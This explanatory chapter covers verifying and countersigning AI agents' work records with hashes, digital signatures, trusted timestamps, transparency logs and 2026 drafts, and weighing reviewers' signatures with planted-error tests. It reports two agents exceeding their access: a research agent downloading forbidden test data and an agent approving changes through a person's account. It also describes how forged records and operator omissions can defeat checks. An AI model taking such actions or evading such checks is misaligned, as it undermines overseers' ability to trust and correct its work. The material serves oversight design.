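The patent panel in *Jex v. Wiese* wanted a witness with too much to lose by lying under oath. An AI model can't take an oath or lose its job. Its signature may be good evidence that a certain program ran and gave a certain answer, but somebody has to decide that the answer is good enough to rely on. That person chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which parts of the record to give it, and any of those choices could have caused the model to miss an error.

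It may also be impossible to question a machine witness later. Litvak notes that companies update several of the models in the study without changing their names, and that the commercial review tools do not disclose a version. Companies also withdraw old models. An investigator who asks the "same" model about its signature two years later may get an answer from a different one. Whoever uses a machine witness should therefore save its instructions, its full answer, the date, and the exact version if it is disclosed.

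The Yang–Mills committee is a good example of people taking responsibility for a check done partly by a machine. Its five members signed a statement of what they had examined. When they released the rest of OpenAI's material, they marked each item as unassessed and listed the known problems, so readers could use the material without assuming the committee had approved it.

An engineer who uses a model to check a report can do the same on a smaller scale:

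> On December 2, 2026, I had GPT-5.6-Sol compare the 40 claims in the battery report with the full record of the run. It could read the record but not change it or run any code. It marked 36 claims as supported, three as misrepresented and one as uncertain. I looked at the evidence for those last four. Two are false. The third is true, but the model had compared it with an earlier version of the analysis. I could not determine whether the fourth is true. I did not check the 36 claims it marked as supported. I have saved the model's instructions and full answer with the record.

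The engineer is responsible for everything in this statement, including how she set up the check. She doesn't vouch for the 36 claims, so her statement is still true if one of them is false. The manager who decides to publish based on her statement is responsible for that decision. If the manager wants someone to vouch for the 36 claims, a person will have to check them.

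## Binding a countersignature to a record with hashes, timestamps and logs

A notebook witness signs the page itself, so the signature stays with what the witness read. An agent's record is a set of files, which anyone with access can copy and edit. If the engineer who checked the battery report emails her statement to a colleague, someone could later edit the record and present her statement with the new version. She needs to tie the statement to one version of the record, to herself and to a time.

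### Hashes and hash chains

SHA-256, the most common kind of hash, turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a witness's statement contains the hash of a record, anyone with a copy can compute its hash and check whether it is the record the witness signed.

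A hash depends on the exact bytes in a file, so two programs can save the same record with its fields in a different order and get different hashes. One solution is to put every record into a standard form before hashing it. Another is to hash the bytes exactly as one party sent them, as in *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. A witness can also avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the file she hashed.

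In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so editing the second of four entries breaks its link to the third. But whoever controls the log can put the second entry's new hash in the third, then update the fourth to match, and the chain will verify again. Deleting the fourth entry requires no such updates, because no later entry contains its hash.

Only someone who kept the original hash of the fourth entry can detect these changes. Kumaresan (2026) calls this saved hash an anchor in *counter-sign*, a proposal for human approval of agents' actions, and warns that the chain is "only as strong as the anchor a relying party retains". A witness who signs the hash of the last entry and keeps a copy provides an anchor. If the operator then rewrites an earlier entry, the chain will no longer match the hash the witness signed, whether or not she read that entry.

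### Digital signatures and countersignatures

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. The check identifies only the key, so something else, such as a company directory, has to connect the key to a person.

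Schaad's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* (RFC 9338), an internet standard, defines a digital countersignature for COSE, a compact message format. Schaad compares it to the signature a notary adds to show that you have signed a document. To countersign a typical COSE message, software combines the message's contents, the first signature and any details the second signer wants to protect, then signs the combination with the second signer's key. RFC 9338 replaced an older method in 2022 because that method sometimes left out the first signature.

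A COSE countersignature, defined in RFC 9338, attests only that the first signature exists. A witness who wants to attest that she read the record has to add a statement saying so. She should put it in one of the countersignature's protected fields, which her signature covers, because anyone can change an unprotected field without invalidating the signature. RFC 9338 also defines an abbreviated countersignature, but it contains only the signature value and so has no protected field for her statement.

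A countersigner should sign the readable record instead of an encrypted copy. Schaad warns that someone can construct an encrypted message that two keys decrypt into completely different texts, and a countersignature on that message would be valid for both.

### Trusted timestamps

A signer can set their own computer's clock to any date. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service, called a time-stamping authority, through the RFC 3161 protocol. The signer's software sends the authority a hash but not the record, and the authority returns the hash and the current time under its own signature. The timestamp shows that the hashed data existed by that time, but the data could be years older.

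When Schaad wrote RFC 9338, COSE had no standard way to include a timestamp. In February 2026, Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* added one for signed messages. An earlier draft, the IETF's *TST Header* (2024), describes one method, in which a timestamping authority timestamps a hash of the message's signature.

A timestamp on the operator's signature doesn't show when the witness countersigned. The simplest solution is for the witness to sign a separate message containing her statement and the record's hash, then have that signature timestamped.

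### A worked countersignature

The colleague who checked the wheat trial in run 417 could make a signed message like this one. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Record | The complete record of run 417, hash 6b1f…c204 |
| Files examined | Final report, hash 90ae…17d3; analysis script, hash e27c…5b88; yield data from the field station's server, hash 3d40…a9f1 |
| Statement | "I read the report and the script. I ran the script on the station's data and got 5.41 and 5.00 tonnes per hectare, as reported. I found no reason for excluding plot 88." |
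| Not examined | The agent's other messages, the original field sheets, and whether the statistical method suits the trial |
| Witness | Her name and the identifier of her public key |
| Signature | Made with her private key, covering everything above |
| Timestamp | November 12, 2026, 15:42 UTC, from an outside authority, covering her signature |

Someone who doubts the result two years later can recompute the hashes, check the signature with her public key, and check the authority's timestamp. Because the hashes are separate, she can still stand by what she said about the report and script if their hashes match but the hash of the full record no longer does. The hash of the station's data identifies the version she used, which matters because her copy did not come from the agent's folder.

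Somebody also has to keep the files. A hash cannot be turned back into a record, so if the company deletes run 417, her signature will refer to something nobody can read.

### Public logs and log witnesses

Even with timestamps, an operator can sign two versions of a record and show each customer the more convenient one. Public append-only logs are meant to make this detectable. Anyone can look up entries in such a log, and whoever runs it is supposed to add entries without changing or removing old ones.

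The log computes a hash for each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash, the root, changes if any entry does. The log regularly publishes a signed checkpoint containing its name, its number of entries and the root. The example checkpoint in *Transparency Log Cosignatures* is for a log with 20,852,163 entries. That log can prove that it contains a given entry by supplying at most 25 other hashes, because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes and 2²⁵ is about 33.6 million.

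The log's operator could still show different trees to different people. In 2016, Syta and colleagues proposed having a large, diverse group of witnesses cosign an authority's statements before anyone relied on them. Current logs use a version of this idea. Under the *tlog witness* specification, the log sends each new checkpoint to outside services, called log witnesses, with a short proof that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. If the new checkpoint extends the last one a log witness verified, that witness returns a timestamped cosignature. People who use the log can require cosignatures from several log witnesses, so that an operator with two versions of the log would have to deceive all of them.

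A log witness never reads the entries, so it would cosign a log of fabricated experiments as long as nobody had altered the old entries. Its cosignature is similar to Hughes's signature in *Hahn v. Wong*, which helped to show only that pages existed by a certain date, although Hughes had read them.

Even the claim of consistency depends on which checkpoints the log witness has seen before. IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), an individual's proposal for logging agents' histories, explains that a first cosignature shows only that the log signed that checkpoint. A dishonest log operator could rewrite the log's history, rename the log, and get a first cosignature on the false version. The proposal therefore lets software report a record as "witnessed" only if the log witness had an earlier checkpoint to compare.

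The number of log witnesses means little if one organization runs them all. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) requires independent log operators to have separate management, keys and points of failure, so several programs on the same company's servers would not qualify.

The wheat trial's witness could put the hash of her signed message in a public log without publishing the message. Her employer would then find it hard to deny that her criticism of plot 88 existed. But as Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out, even a hash reveals that something happened at a certain time. A company that logs every run may therefore reveal to its competitors when it is busy.

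### The 2026 drafts for agent records

Many people proposed formats for signed agent records in 2026. Most of the proposals are individual internet drafts, which are not standards. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless renewed. Some authors have a commercial interest, including Kumaresan of Countersign Labs and Schrock of EMILIA Protocol, Inc.

Three of the drafts focus on recording what an agent did. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash chain of individual events. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the operator signs a record of each important action and sends it to an independent custodian, who adds it to a chain and returns a signed receipt. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) puts a whole session, including tool calls and any visible reasoning, under one signature.

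| Draft | Who signs | What the signature covers | Place for a human reviewer's signature | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | The agent, optionally | One event | None; a field can describe a human override | February 2027 |
| Emirdag | The operator, then the custodian | One important action | None | October 2026 |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Whoever issues the record | The whole session | None | August 2026 |
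| Kumaresan | One or more human approvers | A decision on one proposed action | Yes, for approval or rejection | January 2027 |
| Schrock | One or more human approvers | One exact action, before it happens | Yes, for approval | February 2027 |
| *The Agent Record* | The log's operator and log witnesses | The state of the log | None, but anyone with a key could sign a separate claim | February 2027 |

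The drafts that provide for a person's signature use it to authorize actions, not to review finished work. In one of Kumaresan's examples, an agent asks to publish a post on a company's social media page. The request lists two approvers and their public keys, and sets a limit of 900 seconds for their answers. Each approver signs with their own key, and one rejection stops the post. If they do not answer in time, the request fails and the service signs a receipt for the timeout. These signatures would be good evidence of permission, but would not show that anyone later checked what the agent posted.

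Sharif's field for a human override contains an identifier for the person, their reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. In the March version of the draft, the agent signs with its own private key, so a signed entry about an override is still the agent's account of what a person did. It has the same weakness as the click in the chat window that Zhao did not count as authorization.

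Other drafts describe receipts for single actions. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) lets the party that called a tool add its own signature to the receipt. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes what an agent "was recorded as doing", which leaves open whether the agent did it.

A reviewer can countersign a record without waiting for a draft that has the right field. Emirdag uses signed COSE messages, as do Birkholz and colleagues, and RFC 9338 allows a countersignature on any such message. The claims in *The Agent Record* are another possible model, because each signature covers who is making the claim, what it is about, the claim itself and the evidence. In either case, the people involved have to agree on how to write the witness's statement and the list of files examined, because software can check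 the signature without interpreting either one.

### K-Dense BYOK's notebook

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that combines some of these parts. It is free software that runs a research agent called Kady on a scientist's own computer. Brueckner, Patel and their colleagues all work for the company that makes the software.

The software keeps two records of the work. Kady writes a notebook of hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. To correct an entry, Kady adds a new one, and the old one stays visible with a line through it, as on paper. The application separately logs each of Kady's tool calls, with the time, the model, and the SHA-256 hashes of the files the call read or changed.

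The hashes are useful when files change. Suppose Kady writes that a graph supports a hypothesis, then fixes a bug and regenerates the graph. The old notebook entry now points to a different graph. The hash shows that the file has changed since Kady cited it, so the application flags the citation. A witness who read only the notebook could easily miss the change.

The log also distinguishes what the application observed from what it inferred. If two commands finish before the application can compare the folder, the application marks the link between each command and the changed files as inferred. A link supported only by the model's own statement stays marked as declared.

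Brueckner and colleagues call the notebook "hash-chained" in their title. They describe hashes of files but do not say whether each entry also contains the previous entry's hash. The log is plain text in the project folder on the researcher's computer, and the company keeps no copy. The researcher could therefore edit it. Kady has no tool for writing to the log, but it can run commands with the researcher's permissions, so a command could probably change the log.

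A laboratory could fix this by sending a hash of the log to a colleague or a time-stamping authority at the end of each day. The witness should still know that the log does not record software versions, random seeds or steps that run on rented cloud computers, and that it does not hash files over 512 MB.

The researcher may also share the results without the hashes. Brueckner and colleagues compared K-Dense BYOK with two commercial platforms on twenty research tasks and found that the folders delivered by all three rarely included a list of files with their hashes. A witness who receives a folder without this list should make one before starting to read.

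### How a valid signature can mislead

A false record can pass all the checks. The 28 false records that Dai and colleagues produced with aider had valid seals, and a public log or a trusted timestamp would not have exposed them either. Emirdag defines evidence as showing what someone recorded, not whether the action was correct. A program that displays "verified" next to a record should say that the signature is valid and the file is unchanged, because a hurried reader may take "verified" to mean that the results are right.

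If a witness signs only the hash of the final report, the operator can replace every tool output behind it and her signature will remain valid. She should sign a list containing the hash of each file she relied on. This is harder with a format such as Emirdag's, which records the agent's inputs and outputs as hashes, with optional summaries. A reviewer who receives only the record cannot read the inputs and outputs, so she needs the originals and should check them against the hashes.

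Schrock thinks the gravest risk is that an approver signs one action while the screen displays another. For important actions, the draft requires the amount and recipient to appear on a second screen that the operator does not control. A reviewer has a similar problem if the operator's website displays the record and computes its hash, but she can download the files and compute the hashes on her own computer.

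The operator should not hold the witness's private key, because it could then sign for her. A passkey on her own phone, which she unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN, is safer than a key on the server where the agent runs. At Bashi AI, an agent approved changes through Manji's account, and a signing key that the agent could use would have caused the same confusion over who had approved them. The operator should not have sole control over the directory of public keys either. Schrock notes that an operator with that control could create a key and list it under an approver's name.

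Software that checks signatures can use the wrong key. Two people reviewed the software for *The Agent Record*, and within a day each found a case in which it checked a signature using a key supplied with the record. A forger could invent a record, sign it with a new key and send both, and the signature would pass. The revised proposal calls a passing result "unanchored" unless at least one key reached the checker some other way. Anyone relying on a witness's signature should also get her public key from her or from a directory they trust, rather than from the folder that contains the record.

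A late timestamp leaves time to change the record. If an agent finishes on March 3 and the authority stamps the record on April 20, the operator has almost seven weeks to edit it. Sharif forbids backdating, but the proposed check only confirms that the times in the chain never go backward. An operator who invents a whole session can easily invent times in the right order. A long gap between the claimed time of the work and the outside timestamp is therefore a reason to ask questions.

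Timestamps also matter if someone steals a key. The thief can backdate a statement, and the signature will look genuine. An outside timestamp from before the theft can show that a signature is older. Schrock tells the checking software to answer "indeterminate" when the order matters and there is no such evidence.

Finally, someone can leave a record out. Emirdag numbers the records, so deleting number 58 would leave a gap between 57 and 59. According to the draft, gaps can reveal missing actions even if an attacker controls the recording software. But if the software drops an action before numbering it, the next action becomes number 58 and there is no gap.

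The operator can also omit whole runs. An agent might analyze the wheat data five times, and the operator might submit for countersigning only the run with the largest difference. Every hash and signature would still be valid. To make this harder, the operator could register each run in an outside log before it starts, with a hash of the agent's instructions. The witness could then ask what happened to the other four runs, although she still wouldn't know about a run the operator never registered.

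## Testing a witness and weighing its signature

A signature can be valid, on time and attached to the right file, and still come from a witness who signs everything. To judge how much it should count, compare how often the witness signs true records with how often the same witness signs false ones. The ratio is the weight of the signature:

weight = chance of signing a true record / chance of signing a false record

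If a witness signs 90% of true records and 30% of false ones, the signature has a weight of 3, the ratio of the two rates. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. A weight of 1 means the signature carries no information, because the witness is equally likely to sign a true record or a false one.

The probability that a signed record is true depends on both the signature's weight and how many records were false to begin with. The two are easiest to combine as odds. If one record in ten is false, the odds that a record is true are 9 to 1 before anyone signs. A signature with a weight of 3 triples them to 27 to 1, so one signed record in 28 is false.

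### Weights from the Hearsay experiment

Dai and colleagues measured how often each reader flagged altered and clean records. If we assume a witness signs every record it does not flag, we can use those rates to calculate how much weight each reader's signature should carry. The example below also assumes that 10% of records are false. A company would need its own figure.

Take 1,000 records, of which 100 are false and 900 are true. The human panel flagged 36.5% of altered records, so it would sign 63.5 of the 100 false ones. It flagged 9.6% of clean records, so it would sign 813.6 of the 900 true ones. The share of signed records that are false is then:

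63.5 / (63.5 + 813.6) = 7.2%

The same calculation for the other witnesses gives:

| Witness | Signs true records | Signs false records | Weight | False among signed | True records refused, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who signs everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| Human panel | 90.4% | 63.5% | 1.4 | 7.2% | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.0% | 51.3% | 1.6 | 6.7% | 180 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.8% | 51.3% | 1.8 | 5.7% | 47 |
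| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.3% | 14.8% | 3.9 | 2.7% | 375 |
| Comparison with a separate ledger | 100% | 3.0% | 33 | 0.3% | 0 |

Gemini's signature has twice the weight of Claude's, but Gemini refuses far more true records. It would refuse about 460 of the 1,000 records, including 375 true ones. Claude would refuse about 96, half of them false. If a person needs an hour to check each refusal, using Gemini would take about 365 more hours than using Claude and stop about 36 more false records, or roughly ten hours for each additional false record stopped. That extra time may be worthwhile for a drug trial but not for a weekly sales summary.

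The ledger's advantage in the table is large, but the readers and the ledger were tested on different records. The readers judged 115 pairs of records from runs driven by Claude, while the ledger's figures come from 66 altered and 84 clean records from runs driven by GPT-5.5. The ledger missed 2 of the 66 alterations, which is compatible with a true miss rate of about 10%. At that rate, 1.1% of signed records would be false.

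The alterations were careful single changes, so a clumsier forgery might be easier to notice. A record counts as false here only if someone altered it. An accurate record of a bad analysis counts as true, so the 0.3% is not the chance that the work is wrong.

A witness's signature can also have different weights against different kinds of error. DeepSeek detected 80% of invented entries but only 22% of removed ones, and it flagged 20% of clean records. Its signature therefore has a weight of about 4 against invention and almost exactly 1 against omission, so a company that mainly fears omissions would learn almost nothing from it.

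The weights of two witnesses' signatures can be multiplied only if the witnesses' mistakes are unrelated. That is a poor assumption for two leading AI models, because they share many errors.

### Planting errors to test a witness

A company can test how well a witness catches errors by planting some. It copies old records that somebody has already checked thoroughly and puts one error into each of half the copies. It then mixes all the copies into the witness's ordinary work and counts how many altered and unaltered ones the witness signs. The witness should know that tests occur, but not which records are tests. Someone has to keep a list of the altered copies and remove them afterwards so that nobody uses one by mistake.

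The unaltered copies are as important as the altered ones, because a witness who refuses every record will catch every planted error. Only the unaltered copies will show that the witness also refuses accurate records.

A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If a witness misses a share *m* of errors, the chance of finding all *k* planted errors is (1 − *m*) to the power *k*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

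*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

A witness who catches 20 planted errors out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of errors, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 planted errors without a miss, and getting it below 1% takes 299. The weight of a signature is the share of true records the witness signs divided by the share of false records the witness signs. After a perfect test on 20 true and 20 false records, the weight comes out infinite because the second share is zero. A cautious company would divide by 14% instead and use a weight of about 7. If 10% of all records are false, about 1.5% of the signed ones would then be false.

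The result also depends on which errors the company plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and raised false alarms on 10% of the right ones, which gives their approval a weight of 1.6. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so a company could make a witness look better by planting larger errors.

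Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Litvak considers this the most important limitation of the psychology benchmark, because the errors AI reviewers miss may be the most common ones in real papers. A company can reduce the problem by planting copies of mistakes its agents have made before.

### How rare errors change the witness

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), this happens mostly because people start to demand more evidence before they say a target is there, while their ability to tell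 a target from other items changes little.

A test in which half the records are false may therefore overstate how well a witness does when only one in a hundred is false. These studies concern images, and reading an agent's record is a different task, but a reader who has seen fifty sound records in a row could easily develop the same habit.

One remedy is to plant errors permanently. Airports in many countries project pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and immediately tell a screener who spots one that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried something similar with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real images contained a T. For 50 students, the real images were mixed with 50 extra ones that all contained a T. Another 52 students saw their 50 extra images in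 a single block, and half of those contained a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without the extra images, with no significant increase in false alarms.

In later experiments, the benefit appeared only for targets that resembled the planted ones. If a company plants only wrong numbers, its witness may get better at noticing wrong numbers but not at noticing a missing experiment.

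Permanent tests do not always catch more errors than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Another advantage of permanent tests is that they measure the witness's miss rate under normal conditions, because the tests are part of those conditions. But they are slow, since at one planted error in every 50 records, a test with 20 errors takes 1,000 records.

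### How many steps to repeat

A witness who repeats some of an agent's steps can calculate how likely the sample is to include a false one. Suppose an agent's run has 200 steps, four of them are false, and the witness repeats 20 steps chosen at random. The chance that all four false steps are among the 180 that the witness does not repeat is:

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 = 0.65

The witness therefore has about a 35% chance of repeating at least one false step. For a run of *N* steps with *f* false ones, a witness who repeats *n* of them has a chance of

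1 − C(*N* − *f*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

If a witness repeats 20 of a record's 200 steps and signs because they all match, the same test would also have led to a signature 65% of the time if four of the 200 steps were false. The signature's weight against that fault is therefore only 1/0.65, or about 1.5. The witness would need to repeat 105 steps to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four. If only one step is false, repeating 20 gives a 10% chance of finding it.

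Random sampling is good at finding widespread faults but often misses rare ones, which is another reason to also repeat the most important steps. The formula applies only to the randomly chosen steps. It assumes that the witness recognizes a false step when repeating it, and that nobody knew beforehand which steps the witness would choose.

### *Counting the Bandages*

How much a witness checks can depend on what someone has told it about the agent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this in October with 540 sessions of AI agents.

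In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs that another model had drafted. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some had one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure in a brief took nine lookups.

Lijo first fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty drafts at each level:

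| Lookups allowed | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The reviewer caught nothing by reading the draft alone. One lookup helped more than a randomly chosen one would have, because the reviewer often chose the suspicious line. The reviewer had a perfect score with nine lookups, but by the formula for planted errors, that score is still compatible with a miss rate of 11%.

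Lijo then let the reviewer decide how much to check. The instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and an error that reached the client as ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong. When Lijo truthfully told the reviewer that 2% of drafts were wrong, it usually checked nothing. When the figure was 10% or more, it always checked every line, and it rarely checked only some of the lines at any figure.

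The most useful result for anyone setting up a countersignature came when Lijo gave the reviewer instructions that put the error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 sessions, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. By the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes lost to errors.

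A warning did not solve the problem. In another 40 sessions, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. But whenever a reviewer in these comparisons looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error.

A company should therefore specify which items the witness must check and leave claims about the agent's track record, such as "This agent is almost always right," out of the request. Lijo tested only one model, which followed costs written into its instructions, so the figures may not apply to other models or to people.

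### Signs of an empty signature

Even without a planted-error test, a company can look for signs that a signature involved little or no checking:

- The witness has never refused to sign, asked a question or added a condition.
- The time between opening a record and signing it is too short to read the parts named in the statement.
- The witness signs many records with one click.
- The file server's log shows that the witness never opened the files.
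- Every record gets the same comment.
- The witness could not have changed the outcome, for lack of authority or knowledge.
- The witness has signed records with obvious planted errors.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated the health insurer Cigna and found several of these signs together. A computer flagged claims in which the test did not match the diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ...". One patient, himself a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and an outside doctor eventually ruled that the test had been necessary.

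Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) that a federal judge let part of a lawsuit over the practice proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna had done anything wrong.

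The same person can sign some records after a careful review and others after only a glance. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO), describes a hiring manager who receives red, amber and green scores for job candidates. The manager reads the green candidates' answers but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. If an agent marks some of its own results as "high confidence", a company should check whether the witness spends any time on them.

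None of these signs is conclusive. A witness who has signed 50 records without a refusal may be careless, or the records may all have been true. A witness who catches half of all false records and never refuses a true one has an 8% chance of signing 50 in a row if 10% of records are false, and a 78% chance if 1% are. Planted errors can distinguish a careless witness from a careful one who was given only true records.

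A witness's confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy either. In Dai and colleagues' study, the volunteers' median confidence fell from 52 to 39 as they worked through their lists of records, but their accuracy stayed between 61% and 65%.

### One analysis from start to finish

A real agent run shows how the parts of a countersignature work together. Queen and colleagues had DiscoveryAgent build a model that predicts how mutations change a protein's function. They scored the model on ProteinGym, a public collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In this run, an audit agent discovered a forbidden download of test data.

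The team restored the project to its state at the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, and reran the later rounds. Audits found no further access to the test data. The finished model came third of 113 methods. Its predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.531 with the measurements, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

The team did not collect countersignatures. A laboratory that wanted them for a similar run could ask for these:

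| When | Who signs | Statement | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Project leader | I authorize this run, with access to the listed websites only | The agent can reach other sites |
| At the end | Network administrator | I kept a log of every outside connection, and it shows these downloads | The log has a gap |
| The same day | Time-stamping authority | The record with this hash existed at this time | The hash does not match the record |
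| After the run | Engineer, using a second AI system | The report agrees with the record, except for the listed claims | Someone has not resolved a mismatch |
| After the run | Keeper of the test data | I scored the saved model on the reserved data and got 0.531 | The agent has had access to those data |
| After the run | Protein scientist | I read and understood these parts and repeated these steps | The time was too short, or a step gave a different result |
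| Last | Head of the laboratory | I authorize publication | Any earlier statement is missing |

The order of the checks matters, because several of these people could have honestly signed for the contaminated version. A timestamp would have been valid. The report could have matched the record, since the agent did get the score it reported. The keeper of the test data could have repeated the scoring and got the same number, because a model that has seen the answers does well on them every time. The downloads disqualify the result, so somebody should examine the network log before anyone does the other checks.

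The laboratory can also easily test the administrator's check by arranging 30 practice runs in which an agent downloads a forbidden file. If the administrator finds all 30, the miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%. At that miss rate, if 10% of real runs were contaminated and the administrator never rejected a clean one, about 1% of the runs that passed would be contaminated.

When the administrator finds a forbidden download, nobody should sign the later statements. The laboratory should go back to the last clean state, fix the access rules and rerun the work. The new record will have a new hash, so signatures on the old version will not apply to it, and the engineer, the keeper and the scientist will have to check it again.

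The protein scientist has the hardest statement to word. If the run has 200 steps, she might repeat the division of data into training and test sets, plus 20 other steps chosen at random. She should list those steps in her statement rather than certify that the method is sound. The statisticians who reviewed agents' analyses for Miao and colleagues often disagreed about which ones had major errors. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, so a general verdict may depend heavily on which expert the laboratory asks. She should also leave out any claim about why the model works unless she has tried other reasonable analyses.

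Many parts of a run need no signature. An agent may try dozens of models that nobody will use, and saving the record is enough for those. If a test suite is enough to answer the whole question, the laboratory can keep the test output without asking someone to confirm that the tests passed.

Examining a result before signing may also take more time than it saves. Suppose the scientist's examination takes eight hours, a wrong result would take 100 hours to put right, and she would catch every error. The examination saves time only if more than 8% of results are wrong. If she would catch only half of the errors, that threshold rises to 16%. To use this calculation, the laboratory has to know its error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 8%, it needs to check about 36 results thoroughly and find no errors.

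The laboratory also should not ask a witness to sign when the witness has no time to check, no authority to refuse, or no evidence beyond the agent's own account. If the network log is missing and nobody can repeat the run, the scientist cannot establish whether the agent saw the test data. The laboratory should publish the score without a countersignature and disclose that the log is missing.
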